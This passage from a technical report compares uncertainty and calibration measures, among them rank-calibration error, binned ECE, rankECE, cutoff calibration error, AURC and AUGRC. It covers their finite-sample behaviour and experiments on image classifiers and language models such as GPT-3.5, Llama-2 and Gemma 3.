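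*Assessing Monotone Dependence* (Walz, Eberl and Gneiting, 2025) offers two other measures that avoid the cut-off and, like RCE, accept any range. The C index, from medical statistics, is the probability that the better of two randomly drawn answers of different quality has the lower uncertainty, with half credit for ties. The paper's own measure, the coefficient of monotone association (CMA), does the same but gives more weight to pairs whose answers are further apart in quality percentile. Both measures give 1/2 to a random score, and both equal AUROC when answers are only right or wrong. They reach 1 only if uncertainty completely determines quality and quality never falls as uncertainty decreases.

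CMA also answers the complaint that results depend on the cut-off. Walz and colleagues proved that, for continuous grades,

$$\mathrm{CMA} = 6\int_0^1 \alpha(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{AUROC}_\alpha\,d\alpha$$

where $\mathrm{AUROC}_\alpha$ is the AUROC when the worst share $\alpha$ of answers counts as wrong. Instead of choosing one cut-off, the evaluator averages over all of them. A cut-off at the median gets the most weight, 1.5, and one that counts only the worst tenth as wrong gets 0.54. CMA also stays the same when the grades change their spacing but keep their order, so it passes the square-root test that RCE can fail.

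Walz and colleagues applied CMA to Huang and colleagues' data, across 180 combinations of model, question set, uncertainty measure and correctness function. They concluded that their own measures are only loosely related to what RCE measures, and are easier to use and interpret than RCE. They also provide a significance test for comparing two uncertainty measures on the same answers.

For GPT-3.5's trivia answers, graded by word overlap with the reference, the negative log-likelihood and one minus the average similarity have almost the same CMA (0.783 and 0.780) but very different RCE (0.038 and 0.126). Ties may account for part of the gap in RCE, since the similarity measure can give the same value to many questions on which all the samples agree. Another possible cause is that accuracy does not fall as uncertainty rises over part of the measure's range. Drawing an indication diagram next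 to the plain accuracy of each bin would help to distinguish these causes, which is probably a better use of rank-calibration than picking the measure with the lowest RCE.

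## What a finite sample can reveal about calibration

The comparison of Scores A and B assumed that each bin's true accuracy was known. In practice, an evaluator must estimate accuracy at each level of confidence from a limited set of checked answers. This makes ECE hard to measure and affects RCE differently.

### How the bins change ECE

The usual estimate of ECE depends on where the bins begin and end. Suppose a model gives 100 answers a confidence of 0.78 and gets 88 of them right, and gives another 100 answers a confidence of 0.82 and gets 72 right. Five equal-width bins have an edge at 0.8, which separates the two groups. Confidence and accuracy differ by 0.10 in each group, so the estimated ECE is 0.10. Four equal-width bins put both groups in the top bin, where average confidence and accuracy are both 0.80, so the estimated ECE is 0.

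Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, proved that binning can hide calibration error whatever set of bins is used. Suppose one bin holds confidences spread evenly from 0.4 to 0.6, and that range is divided into 100 equal slices, with every answer right in one slice, wrong in the next, and so on. The bin's average confidence and accuracy are both 0.5, so its gap is 0. But at each level of confidence the answers are either all right or all wrong, so the true gap averages 0.5. Kumar and colleagues also proved that, with unlimited data, binning can only reduce the measured error, by letting errors in opposite directions cancel within a bin, and never overstates it.

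Kumar and colleagues found signs that binning understates calibration error in a real image classifier. They recalibrated the classifier with Platt scaling on 20,000 labelled ImageNet images, used 5,000 more to place the bins, and measured the error on another 25,000. With 15 bins, the root-mean-square calibration error was about 0.02. The measured error was higher with more bins, and they concluded that the true error was at least twice the 15-bin estimate.

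An estimate can also rise with the number of bins because each bin then holds fewer answers, so its accuracy differs more from its confidence by chance, even if the model is perfectly calibrated. Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, calculated this bias for calibrated predictions spread evenly from 0 to 1. When the number of answers $n$ is much larger than the number of equal-width bins $K$, the binned estimate of the average squared gap is about $K/(6n)$, although the true value is 0. With 1,000 answers, 10 bins give 0.0017 and 50 bins give 0.0083. The second figure equals the average squared gap for a model whose confidence is off by about nine percentage points everywhere.

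So a calibration estimate can miss real errors if it uses too few bins and show false ones if it uses too many. *Estimating Expected Calibration Errors* (Posocco and Bonnefoy, 2021) sets the number of bins to the square root of the number of answers, which gives 100 bins for 10,000 answers. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) balances these two problems by using the cube root, which gives about 22. Neither rule can be right for every model, because the best number of bins depends on how quickly accuracy changes with confidence, which is what the evaluator is trying to find out.

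Posocco and Bonnefoy also tried bins with equal numbers of answers, a version that divides each answer between the two nearest bins, and a smooth curve without bins, which still requires choosing how much to smooth. To judge these methods, they had to simulate data for which they could compute a near-exact calibration error. Even that "ground truth" was a binned ECE, computed with 2,000 bins and two million points.

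### Why no estimator works for every score

A cleverer estimator can't remove the problem entirely. The relevant result concerns squared ECE, the average of the squared gap between confidence and accuracy, which is also the reliability part of the Brier score. With $Z$ for confidence and $Y$ for the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), it is

$$\mathrm{ECE}_2 = \mathbb{E}\bigl[(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid Z] - Z)^2\bigr]$$

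Suppose a model can give any confidence in some small interval around a value $c$. Chatterjee and Barber, adapting a 2024 theorem by Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, state that for every estimator $\hat E_n$ based on $n$ answers,

$$\sup_P \bigl|\mathbb{E}[\hat E_n] - \mathrm{ECE}_2\bigr| \ge \frac{c(1-c)}{2}$$

The supremum is over all distributions $P$ of questions and outcomes, so for any estimator there is some $P$ on which its average result is wrong by about this much or more. At $c = 0.5$ the bound is 0.125, however many answers the evaluator collects.

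The number comes from comparing two models. Both give confidences extremely close to 0.5 and never give the same one twice. Each answer from the first model is right with probability one half, so the model is almost perfectly calibrated and its squared ECE is about 0. For the second model, a coin toss made in advance for each confidence value determines whether answers at that value are all right or all wrong. Accuracy at each value is therefore 0 or 1, and squared ECE is about 0.25. A sample contains each confidence value at most once, so the two models produce data that look the same. Any estimator therefore gives the same average result for both, and that result must differ from at least one of the true values by at least 0.125.

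The second model is very artificial. Accuracy in real models probably changes fairly smoothly with confidence. An evaluator who assumes this can estimate ECE well, but the theorem means that the data can't confirm the assumption.

It also doesn't apply to scores with only a few possible values. If a language model states its confidence only in steps of ten percentage points, there are eleven possible values, and with enough answers at each, the evaluator can compare accuracy with confidence directly. Kumar and colleagues use this to make the calibration of a continuous score measurable. They fit a smooth correction, then replace each corrected score with the average in its bin. With 100 bins, the calibration error was 35% lower than histogram binning's on CIFAR-10 images and about 80% lower on ImageNet. However, answers in the same bin become tied, so the score can no longer rank them.

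### rankECE, a comparison of neighbours

Chatterjee and Barber's own measure, rankECE, avoids choosing bins. Take each answer's residual, which is its outcome minus its confidence. Sort the answers by confidence, multiply each residual by the next one, add the products and divide by $n$:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{rankECE}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}(Y_{(i)} - Z_{(i)})(Y_{(i+1)} - Z_{(i+1)})$$

The subscript $(i)$ means the $i$-th answer in sorted order. For example, four answers with confidences 0.2, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.8 and outcomes 0, 1, 1 and 1 have residuals −0.2, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The products of neighbouring residuals are −0.14, 0.21 and 0.06. They add up to 0.13, and dividing by 4 gives 0.0325.

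The method multiplies the residuals of two different answers because squaring a single residual would count chance as miscalibration. An answer with a confidence of 0.5 always has a squared residual of 0.25, even if that confidence is well calibrated. If two answers have the same confidence and independent outcomes, the chance variation cancels on average, and the expected product of their residuals equals the squared gap between confidence and accuracy at that level. Neighbours in the sorted list have nearly the same confidence, so their expected product is close to that squared gap.

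On average, rankECE is never negative and never exceeds squared ECE. (A single sample can give a negative value.) With at least four answers, its expected value is zero only if the model is perfectly calibrated, whereas binned ECE can be zero for a badly calibrated one. Chatterjee and Barber also bound how far a sample estimate can be from its expected value. With 95% probability, the difference is at most

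$$\sqrt{\frac{81\ln(2/0.05)}{32\,n}}$$

which is about 0.031 for 10,000 answers. That is a loose guarantee. A squared ECE of 0.031 is what a model gets if its confidence is off by 17.5 percentage points everywhere. The estimate usually does much better. For a calibrated model and a large sample, another of their results puts its standard deviation at no more than $0.25/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.0025 for 10,000 answers. A test at the 5% level would then flag any result above about 0.004, which corresponds to a constant gap of about 6.4 points.

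How closely rankECE approaches squared ECE depends on how much the gap between accuracy and confidence moves up and down as confidence rises. The sum of all these movements is the total variation, $V$, and

$$\bigl|\mathrm{rankECE} - \mathrm{ECE}_2\bigr| \le \frac{V+1}{n}$$

If the gap rises from −0.1 to 0.1 and falls back to −0.1, $V$ is 0.4, and with 10,000 answers the difference is at most 0.00014. Chatterjee and Barber also consider a harder case, in which the model alternates between being underconfident and overconfident by 0.2 for 25 cycles, so squared ECE is 0.04. Ten bins can detect at most 0.016 of it, while the expected rankECE with 2,000 answers is at least 0.0295. But if there are ten times as many cycles as answers, rankECE falls below 0.0002 and misses almost all of the error. The impossibility result makes some failure of this kind unavoidable.

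They tested the method on reviews from Amazon and Yelp, with four existing classifiers that estimate the probability that a review is positive. They repeatedly drew samples of 100 to 10,000 from 50,000 reviews per site and compared rankECE with binned estimates. rankECE was the closest to the reference value for all four classifiers. Ten bins worked well for only two of them, and using one bin for every 20 reviews consistently gave estimates that were too high.

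The reference value was itself a binned estimate, corrected for bias and calculated from all 50,000 reviews, so it would miss any error finer than its bins. Simulations partly avoid this problem because their true value is known. rankECE also came closer to the true value than the binned estimates did across nine simulated relationships between confidence and accuracy.

Despite its name, rankECE measures calibration, while RCE measures how well the scores are ordered. Suppose a perfectly calibrated score is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and every value is then halved. The order is unchanged, so RCE is still 0. But answers that are right 80% of the time now have a confidence of 0.40, and squared ECE rises from 0 to 0.083, which rankECE would detect. RankECE also requires probabilities, so it can't be applied directly to semantic entropy or log-likelihood.

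### What other calibration measures guarantee

Other researchers have replaced ECE with quantities that they can estimate from a finite sample. In *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025) say a measure should be testable, meaning that a finite sample gives a reliable estimate of it, and actionable, meaning that people can safely base decisions on the score when the measure is low. ECE is actionable but not testable.

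Distance from calibration, which Błasiok and colleagues proposed in 2023, is the average amount by which a score differs from the nearest perfectly calibrated one. It is testable, with an error that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, but Rossellini and colleagues show that it isn't actionable. Their example, restated in terms of answers, is a model that is right 75% of the time and gives right answers a confidence of 0.749 and wrong ones 0.751. A constant 0.75 would be perfectly calibrated, so the distance is only 0.001. Yet someone who accepts answers at 0.75 or above would accept all the wrong ones and reject all the right ones. The ranking is completely reversed, so the AUROC is 0, and RCE is 0.375 by the definition in the previous section.

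Rossellini and colleagues propose cutoff calibration error instead. It adds up the residuals over any unbroken range of confidence, divides by the total number of answers, and takes the largest result, ignoring its sign:

$$\sup_{I}\bigl|\mathbb{E}[(Y-Z)\,\mathbf{1}\{Z \in I\}]\bigr|$$

For the four answers above, the worst range runs from 0.3 to 0.8. Its residuals add up to 1.2, so the estimate is 1.2/4 = 0.30. If the loss from each decision lies between 0 and 1, an order-preserving relabelling of the scores can improve threshold-based decisions by at most twice the cutoff error, so a low value guarantees that little improvement is possible. With probability $1-\delta$, the sampling error for $n$ answers is at most $(20 + \sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta)})/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.22 for 10,000 answers at 95%. This bound shrinks at a good rate as $n$ grows, but its constant is so large that the guarantee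 is of little use for a typical benchmark.

The restriction to order-preserving changes matters because a model with a low cutoff error can still have answers in the wrong order. Bairaktari and colleagues remove this restriction. They prove that no measure can both protect someone who acts on the exact predictions and go to zero on large samples from every calibrated model, so they have the user round each prediction before acting on it. In their measure, soft-binned calibration decision loss (SCDL), the rounding depends on the size of the error. In their simulations, SCDL continued to track the losses from bad decisions when the best correction changed the order of the scores, but cutoff error did not.

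| Measure | What a low value guarantees | Sampling error for $n$ answers |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | No relabelling would much improve decisions | No bound without assumptions |
| Distance from calibration | A calibrated score is close by, but decisions may be poor | Proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$ |
| Cutoff calibration error | No order-preserving relabelling would much improve decisions | Proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$ |
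| SCDL | No relabelling would much improve decisions based on rounded scores | Slightly more than $1/\sqrt{n}$ |
| rankECE | No relabelling with only a few changes of direction would much improve decisions | Proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$ |

### How chance affects the RCE estimate

RCE has no comparable theory, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge, but some of the estimate's behaviour follows from simple counting. The calculations below are original to this report and assume that no two bins have the same observed accuracy.

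Start with a continuous score that is unrelated to correctness. With $B$ bins, the bin in place $i$ by uncertainty has an uncertainty percentile of $(i-1)/(B-1)$. If it is in place $j$ by accuracy, its correctness percentile is $(j-1)/(B-1)$. All values of $j$ are equally likely, because only chance determines which bin looks most accurate. The average of $|i-j|$ over all pairs of places is $(B^2-1)/(3B)$, so the average estimate is

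$$\frac{B^2-1}{3B}\cdot\frac{1}{B-1} = \frac{B+1}{3B}$$

With Huang and colleagues' 20 bins, a score unrelated to correctness has an average measured RCE of 0.35, and individual results typically differ from that by about 0.05. Its true RCE is 0.50 because all its answers tie for expected correctness, but in a sample chance always puts the bins in some order. Collecting more answers doesn't close this gap, since bins with equal true accuracy still end up in a random order.

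With 20 bins, a useless score gets an RCE of 0.35 on average, so a published value of 0.35 doesn't show that a score is better than useless, even though it is well below the nominal 0.50 for a useless score. Huang and colleagues report 0.332 for semantic entropy and 0.359 for another measure of how much the sampled answers vary, both for Llama-2 on SQuAD with word-overlap grading. Either value could come from a score unrelated to correctness. The AUROC at a few cut-offs, or CMA, would help determine whether these two measures are related to it.

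Ties cause an error in the other direction, since a constant score gets an estimate of 0.50 instead of 0. This may explain one of the worst results in Huang and colleagues' tables, an RCE of 0.487 for GPT-3.5's stated confidence on Natural Questions, a set of questions typed into Google. A nearly reversed ranking could also produce that value. But the estimate varied by only 0.005 when they resampled the data. That fits ties better, because they keep the estimate close to 0.50 in any sample.

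Small differences in accuracy between bins can inflate the estimated RCE even when no bins are tied. Score B's five bins have true accuracies from 0.66 down to 0.62, in perfect order, so its true RCE is 0. With 100 answers per bin, each observed accuracy has a standard error of about 0.048, larger than the 0.04 difference between the best and worst bins. Two neighbouring bins therefore come out in the wrong order about 44% of the time. Under a normal approximation, the estimated RCE averages about 0.32, not far below the 0.40 expected from five bins in random order. It would take about 18,000 answers per bin to order each neighbouring pair correctly about 98% of the time.

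Score A's accuracies are much further apart, so its estimate stays near 0.10. With 500 answers in all, an evaluator would therefore usually find that Score A has the lower RCE, although Score B's is lower when computed from the true accuracies. Score A is more useful, so the noise happens to lead to the better choice, but the evaluator would not be measuring RCE as it is defined.

| Score | RCE from the true accuracies | Average estimate from a sample |
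|---|---|---|
| Continuous, unrelated to correctness, 20 bins | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| The same value for every answer, 20 bins | 0 | 0.50 |
| Score A, five bins of 100 answers | 0.10 | about 0.10 |
| Score B, five bins of 100 answers | 0 | about 0.32 |

Huang and colleagues' check on sample size shows the same tendency. They recalculated RCE for GPT-3.5 on subsets of the trivia questions, always with 20 bins. With word-overlap grading, the negative log-likelihood had an RCE of 0.061 on a fifth of the questions, 0.048 on two fifths and 0.038 on all of them. The RCE of semantic entropy fell from 0.098 to 0.059. All six measures they tested had a lower RCE on the full set than on a fifth of it, under both ways of grading. They describe the results as fairly stable, which is reasonable for the order of the measures, since the likelihood had the lowest RCE throughout, but the RCE values are less comparable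 across sample sizes. Their set of scientific abstracts has only 1,000 items, or 50 per bin, so its size may explain part of its higher RCE for most measures.

An evaluator can allow for much of this by repeatedly shuffling the scores among the answers and recalculating RCE each time. If the real RCE is no lower than most of the shuffled values, the sample gives no evidence that the score puts answers in a useful order. When RCE is small, a more useful check is to fit a curve in which accuracy always falls as uncertainty rises, simulate outcomes from it, and see how large an RCE chance alone produces. When comparing two measures, it also helps to use the same answers and number of bins for both.

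## Experiments on classifiers: calibration and ranking come apart

Much of the experimental evidence on calibration comes from image classifiers. Each image has one agreed label, so every answer is either right or wrong, and researchers can train the same network several times to check that a result holds. Classifiers are therefore well suited to testing whether correcting a score's calibration also improves its ranking of answers.

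### Overconfident networks and a one-number repair

Guo and colleagues tested neural networks on six image datasets and four document datasets, measuring ECE with 15 bins. Their best-known comparison uses CIFAR-100, a set of small colour photographs in 100 categories. LeNet, a five-layer design from 1998, had an ECE of 4.85%. A much newer 110-layer ResNet was more accurate but had an ECE of 16.53%, because its average confidence was far above its accuracy. Most of the other networks had an ECE between 4% and 10%.

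The researchers changed one feature of a network at a time to look for causes. ECE rose with more layers, wider layers, batch normalization (a way of rescaling signals during training) and less weight decay (a penalty that keeps the network's weights small). They did not claim that these features cause miscalibration, but their training curves suggest a mechanism. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. Once a network labels nearly all its training images correctly, it can reduce this loss further only by becoming more confident. Late in one ResNet's training, its probabilities for new images got worse, as measured by this loss, while its error rate fell from 29% to 27%.

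Temperature scaling removed most of the miscalibration. Guo and colleagues chose the temperature that minimised the loss on 5,000 held-out images, and the ResNet's ECE fell from 16.53% to 1.26%. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, temperature scaling reduced the ECE of a 161-layer network from 6.28% to 1.99%. Matrix scaling is more flexible because it fits a full linear transformation of the logits, which takes 10,100 parameters for 100 labels. It overfitted the held-out images and raised the ResNet's ECE to 25.49%. Temperature scaling needed only one parameter because the networks' main fault was that they were generally overconfident.

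### Later networks broke the pattern

Later studies showed that modern networks are not always overconfident. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) compared 180 image models from 16 families, using ECE with 100 bins of equal size. Vision transformers and MLP-Mixers were among the best-calibrated families. Both were highly accurate and better calibrated than the older image networks Guo and colleagues studied. Unlike those networks, neither relies on convolutions, which are small sliding filters.

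Temperature scaling did not remove the difference, so average overconfidence was not the only cause. Size didn't explain it either. Larger models in most families had a somewhat higher ECE and a lower error rate, but vision transformers were better calibrated than BiT, a family of ResNets, at any given accuracy. Pretraining on more data had no consistent effect. For one BiT network, ECE after temperature scaling was 0.0185 with 1.3 million images, 0.0182 with 12.8 million and 0.0185 with 300 million. Minderer and colleagues suspected that the architecture itself was responsible. On images unlike the training data, such as blurred photographs or drawings, larger models were better calibrated, the reverse of the pattern on ordinary images.

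*Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (2024) found that ImageNet networks were mostly underconfident. Average ECE was 4.40% for vision transformers, 15.26% for ResNets and 16.46% for ConvNeXt, a convolutional design from 2022. Newer models are therefore not reliably better calibrated, and they may be either overconfident or underconfident. The paper also cites a 2023 comparison of 523 ImageNet classifiers in which calibration varied by model family but was unrelated to accuracy or size. Evaluators therefore have to measure the calibration of each model.

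### Why a repair can leave the ranking alone

Suppose a model's answers fall into three equally large groups, and an evaluator repairs the confidence with a strictly increasing function:

| Group | Confidence before repair | Confidence after repair | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.826 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.824 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.600 | 0.60 |

ECE falls from 0.197 to 0.017, but Group 1 still has the highest confidence even though Group 2 is more accurate. A user who accepts only the most confident third of the answers gets the same answers as before, and 20% of them are wrong. Accepting Group 2 instead would give 15% errors, but no increasing function can put Group 2 first. AUROC, AURC and RCE don't change either.

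When there are more than two labels, temperature scaling can change the order in which some answers rank, so its effect on ranking has to be tested by experiment. Early findings conflicted. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* cites one team that argued in 2022 that calibration can make abstention worse, and another that found in 2023 that temperature scaling sometimes improves it.

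### The selective-classification gap

*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* compares each classifier with an ideal ordering in which every right answer comes before every wrong one. If the classifier's overall accuracy is $a$, the ideal accuracy at coverage $c$ is 1 as long as $c \le a$, and $a/c$ after that, because the right answers have run out. The selective-classification gap is the difference from the accuracy actually achieved:

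$$\Delta(c) = \min\left(1, \frac{a}{c}\right) - \mathrm{acc}(c)$$

Averaging the gap over all levels of coverage gives the excess AURC (E-AURC), which is the AURC minus the lowest AURC possible at that accuracy.

The paper divides an upper bound on the gap into five parts: noise in the labels, the limits of the model, poor ranking, chance in a finite sample, and practical problems such as a change in the data. The ranking part at coverage $c$ is

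$$\varepsilon_{\text{rank}}(c) = \mathbb{E}[\eta \mid \text{best share } c] - \mathbb{E}[\eta \mid \text{accepted share } c]$$

where $\eta$ is the true probability that an answer is right. If all answers within each of the three groups above are equally likely to be right, the ranking part at one-third coverage is 0.85 − 0.80 = 0.05, both before and after the repair.

The parts of the decomposition bound the size of the gap but need not add up to it. The formula for the model's limits also has a flaw in the two-label case, because it subtracts the probability that the label is 1 from the probability that the prediction is right. When the label is certainly 0 and the model correctly predicts 0, the formula gives an error of 1 instead of 0. The ranking part, which is the one that matters for calibration, doesn't have this problem.

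The experiments used three networks of increasing capacity and averaged five training runs. Besides ordinary softmax confidence and temperature scaling, they tested a deep ensemble, which averages the predictions of five networks trained from different random starts. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), a thesis that includes these experiments, gives the results for Stanford Cars, photographs of 196 kinds of car:

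| Network | Method | E-AURC (lower is better) | ECE (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | Softmax | 0.176 | 0.110 |
| | Temperature scaling | 0.177 | 0.025 |
| | Ensemble | 0.159 | 0.025 |
| ResNet-18 | Softmax | 0.030 | 0.040 |
| | Temperature scaling | 0.029 | 0.027 |
| | Ensemble | 0.022 | 0.025 |
| WideResNet-50 | Softmax | 0.026 | 0.017 |
| | Temperature scaling | 0.026 | 0.017 |
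| | Ensemble | 0.020 | 0.015 |

For the small network, temperature scaling removed more than three quarters of the ECE but left the gap almost unchanged. This is good evidence that the swaps temperature scaling makes are too few or too minor to matter much here. The ensemble improved both measures. For the small network, it had the same ECE as temperature scaling but a smaller gap, so ECE alone would not have revealed the difference.

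The ensemble's advantage may not be entirely due to better ranking, because averaging five networks also changes the answers. E-AURC still depends on accuracy, even though it subtracts the AURC of an ideal ordering. At accuracy $a$, a score that orders answers at random has an E-AURC of $-a\ln a$, which is 0.25 at 70% accuracy and 0.09 at 90%. An ensemble that only made fewer mistakes could therefore lower its E-AURC without ordering its answers any better. Reporting AUROC as well would help separate the two effects.

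A further experiment gives more direct evidence about ranking. The researchers trained a small second network to predict a ResNet-18's mistakes from its internal features, then compared the squared errors of the second network and the ResNet's confidence. On CIFAR-100, the second network's advantage grew considerably during training for both ordinary and temperature-scaled confidence, but stayed near zero for the ensemble. The single network's features evidently contained information about its mistakes that its confidence didn't reflect. Miscalibration also increases squared error, so it could explain part of the advantage, but temperature scaling should have removed much of it.

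### Good calibration from binning, at a cost to ranking

Histogram binning replaces each confidence with the accuracy of its bin, and Guo and colleagues found it less effective than temperature scaling on most image datasets. *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* shows that this result depended on how they applied binning. The usual method sets up a separate yes-or-no problem for each label. With 1,000 labels and 25,000 images, each problem has only about 25 positive examples. Recalibrating each label separately can also change the predicted label.

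The paper replaces these problems with a single question: is the prediction correct? A classifier with 80% accuracy then has 20,000 positive examples and 5,000 negative ones, and its predictions stay the same. The average ECE on ImageNet, in percent, was:

| Repair | ResNet | ConvNeXt | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.26 | 16.46 | 4.40 |
| Temperature scaling | 2.65 | 3.67 | 4.09 |
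| Temperature scaling, single question | 1.89 | 2.25 | 2.96 |
| Histogram binning, one problem per label | 7.49 | 5.13 | 6.59 |
| Histogram binning, single question | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

Across images and text, histogram binning with the single question had or tied for the lowest ECE in 19 of 20 combinations of dataset and model family. Temperature scaling was less dependable than in 2017. For a vision transformer on ImageNet-21K, which has 10,450 categories, temperature scaling raised ECE from 6.27% to 8.92%, while binning reduced it to 0.12%.

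Histogram binning is therefore the best choice by ECE. For ranking predictions, however, the paper recommends temperature scaling or isotonic regression because they improve AUROC. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* reports that the same study found that histogram binning consistently lowers AUROC.

Binning can lower AUROC because it ties answers that had different scores. If a calibrated score is spread evenly from 0 to 1, its AUROC is 5/6, and sorting it into $K$ equal bins lowers that by $1/(3K^2)$. Ten bins would lower it by only 0.003. The loss can be much larger when confidences are concentrated in a narrow range. If 90% of answers have confidence above 0.9, ten equal-width bins put that 90% in one bin, and a user who wants only the safest half of the answers has to choose among them at random. Binning doesn't always lower AUROC, because it can also correct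 the order of groups, as it does for Score A.

### AURC against AUGRC

These experiments mostly measure ranking by AURC or a variant of it. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, argue that AURC gives too much weight to a few confident mistakes, and propose the area under the generalized risk-coverage curve (AUGRC). Generalized risk is the share of all answers that the system both accepts and gets wrong. If a system accepts 10 answers out of 100 and 2 of those are wrong, its selective risk is 20% but its generalized risk is 2%.

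The two measures weight mistakes differently. Sort $N$ answers from most to least confident and suppose the answer in place $t$ is wrong. Once the system has accepted $s$ answers, with $s \ge t$, this mistake adds $1/s$ to selective risk but only $1/N$ to generalized risk. Averaging over all levels of coverage, it adds

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{s=t}^{N}\frac{1}{s} \ \text{ to AURC} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{N-t+1}{N^2} \ \text{ to AUGRC}$$

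With 20 answers, a mistake in first place adds 0.180 to AURC and one in last place adds 0.0025, a ratio of 72 to 1. For AUGRC the ratio is 20 to 1, and a mistake's contribution falls by the same amount with each place.

Traub and colleagues illustrate the consequences with three ways of ranking 20 predictions. The first two have the same accuracy and AUROC, but the second has a better AURC. The third is worse than the first on both accuracy and AUROC, yet its AURC is also better. These three rankings reproduce the pattern:

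| Ranking | Places of the mistakes | Accuracy | AUROC | AURC (lower is better) | AUGRC (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1, 19, 20 | 85% | 0.667 | 0.188 | 0.058 |
| Q | 12, 13, 15 | 85% | 0.667 | 0.071 | 0.058 |
| R | 10, 11, 14, 15 | 80% | 0.625 | 0.110 | 0.085 |

Ranking P puts two of its three mistakes at the bottom, where they affect the score least. Its other mistake, in first place, accounts for 96% of its AURC. P and Q have the same AUGRC and R has the worst, which agrees with both accuracy and AUROC.

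That agreement holds in general, because for large samples

$$\mathrm{AUGRC} = (1-\mathrm{AUROC})\,a(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2$$

AUGRC therefore always improves when either accuracy or AUROC rises and the other stays the same. It equals half the probability that, of two answers drawn at random, either both are wrong or one is wrong and has higher confidence than the right one. When two scores rate the same answers, accuracy is fixed, so AUGRC and AUROC always rank the scores in the same order. AUGRC's advantage over AUROC is that it also reflects accuracy when the scores rate different answers, and can average a graded loss.

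Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence scores on six image datasets, resampling each test set 500 times. Using AUGRC instead of AURC changed the top three scores on five of the six datasets. On the original test sets, the top three changed on only three datasets, and the same score or tied scores came first under both measures on all six. Some lower-ranked scores moved several places, including one that rose from seventh to second on BREEDS, a dataset of broad object categories. No score beat ordinary softmax confidence in every test, including those on altered or unfamiliar images.

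One comparison on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten categories, shows that the problem in the toy example also occurs with real data. A method trained with an explicit option to abstain was more accurate and ranked its answers better than one based on repeated random runs of a network, but its AURC was worse. Four very confident mistakes, out of 446, caused the early peaks in its risk-coverage curve. The images it got wrong most confidently were ambiguous or mislabelled, so its worse AURC may partly reflect faults in the dataset. With 10,000 test images, a mistake on the most confident answer has 9.8 times the average weight in AURC, compared with about twice the average in AUGRC.

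Still, AURC is the better choice for some users. Suppose a clinic lets a system decide only the 10% of cases it is most confident about and sends the rest to doctors. With Ranking P, one of the two accepted answers is wrong, while with Ranking Q both are right. AUGRC is the same for both rankings because P's early mistake is offset by better results at coverage levels the clinic will never use. AURC averages selective risk, so it reflects the large difference between P and Q at low coverage. Traub and colleagues accept that selective risk suits a system with a fixed threshold, and suggest measuring AUGRC over part of the curve if some coverage levels are irrelevant.

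The choice between AUGRC and AURC therefore depends partly on who will use the measure. AUGRC seems better for comparing methods before anyone has chosen a threshold, particularly if some labels are doubtful. AURC makes sense where confident mistakes are the main danger and someone has checked the labels of the most confident errors. If the intended coverage is known, the selective risk at that coverage is more informative than either measure.

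### A first test on language models

*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* extends the gap experiments to Gemma 3, a family of language models from Google. The models answered multiple-choice questions from ARC-Challenge, which covers school science, and MMLU, which covers many academic subjects. Confidence was the probability of the first answer token, which makes the model work much like a classifier with a few labels.

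On ARC-Challenge, the 12-billion-parameter model had higher accuracy than the 4-billion-parameter model (68.9% versus 56.2%) and a lower E-AURC (0.091 versus 0.114). Question difficulty affected E-AURC much more than model size did. For the smaller model, E-AURC was 0.018 on the easiest quarter of MMLU and 0.316 on the quarter with the noisiest questions. Accuracy probably explains part of both differences in E-AURC.

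The researchers then compared temperature scaling with an ensemble of five fine-tuned copies of the smaller model. Temperature scaling reduced ECE but left the gap unchanged, while the ensemble reduced both. Calibration error was also corrected less fully than on many image sets, with ECE still at 0.084 on MMLU. Image classifiers showed the same pattern, which makes it more likely that calibration and ranking are separate in general, although the ensemble may again have benefited from better answers.

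Classifier experiments are persuasive because an answer key settles which answers are right and researchers can change the score while keeping the questions fixed. Multiple choice preserves both conditions, but free-form text has no fixed list of answers. The paper notes that researchers have no agreed way to turn the probabilities of a whole sequence into a score for abstaining, and that small changes to a prompt can outweigh the effects under study. The paper's gap also counts each answer as entirely right or wrong. The classifier results are therefore strong evidence that better calibration need not improve ranking, but they can't establish which ranking measure works best for a summary or explanation that is only partly right.

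## Experiments on language models

An evaluator who tests a language model on free text must first decide how to grade the answers. In the first experiments with RCE, that decision sometimes changed the results as much as the choice of uncertainty measure did.

### The 2024 tests of rank-calibration

Huang and colleagues tested RCE on three models from 2023: Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama-2, its chat version fine-tuned to follow instructions, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo. All three answered 11,322 questions from TriviaQA, 3,600 from Natural Questions and 10,570 from SQuAD, whose prompts include a passage that contains the answer. GPT-3.5 also wrote titles for 1,000 abstracts of COVID-19 papers, a set called Meadow.

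They graded each answer using several measures of its similarity to a reference answer. Rouge-1 and Rouge-L count shared words, METEOR also considers word order, and BERT similarity compares numerical representations of the two texts. They had no budget for human graders. They repeated every calculation on 20 bootstrap samples, each drawn at random with replacement from the same questions, so their error bars don't reflect how results would vary with a different prompt or model.

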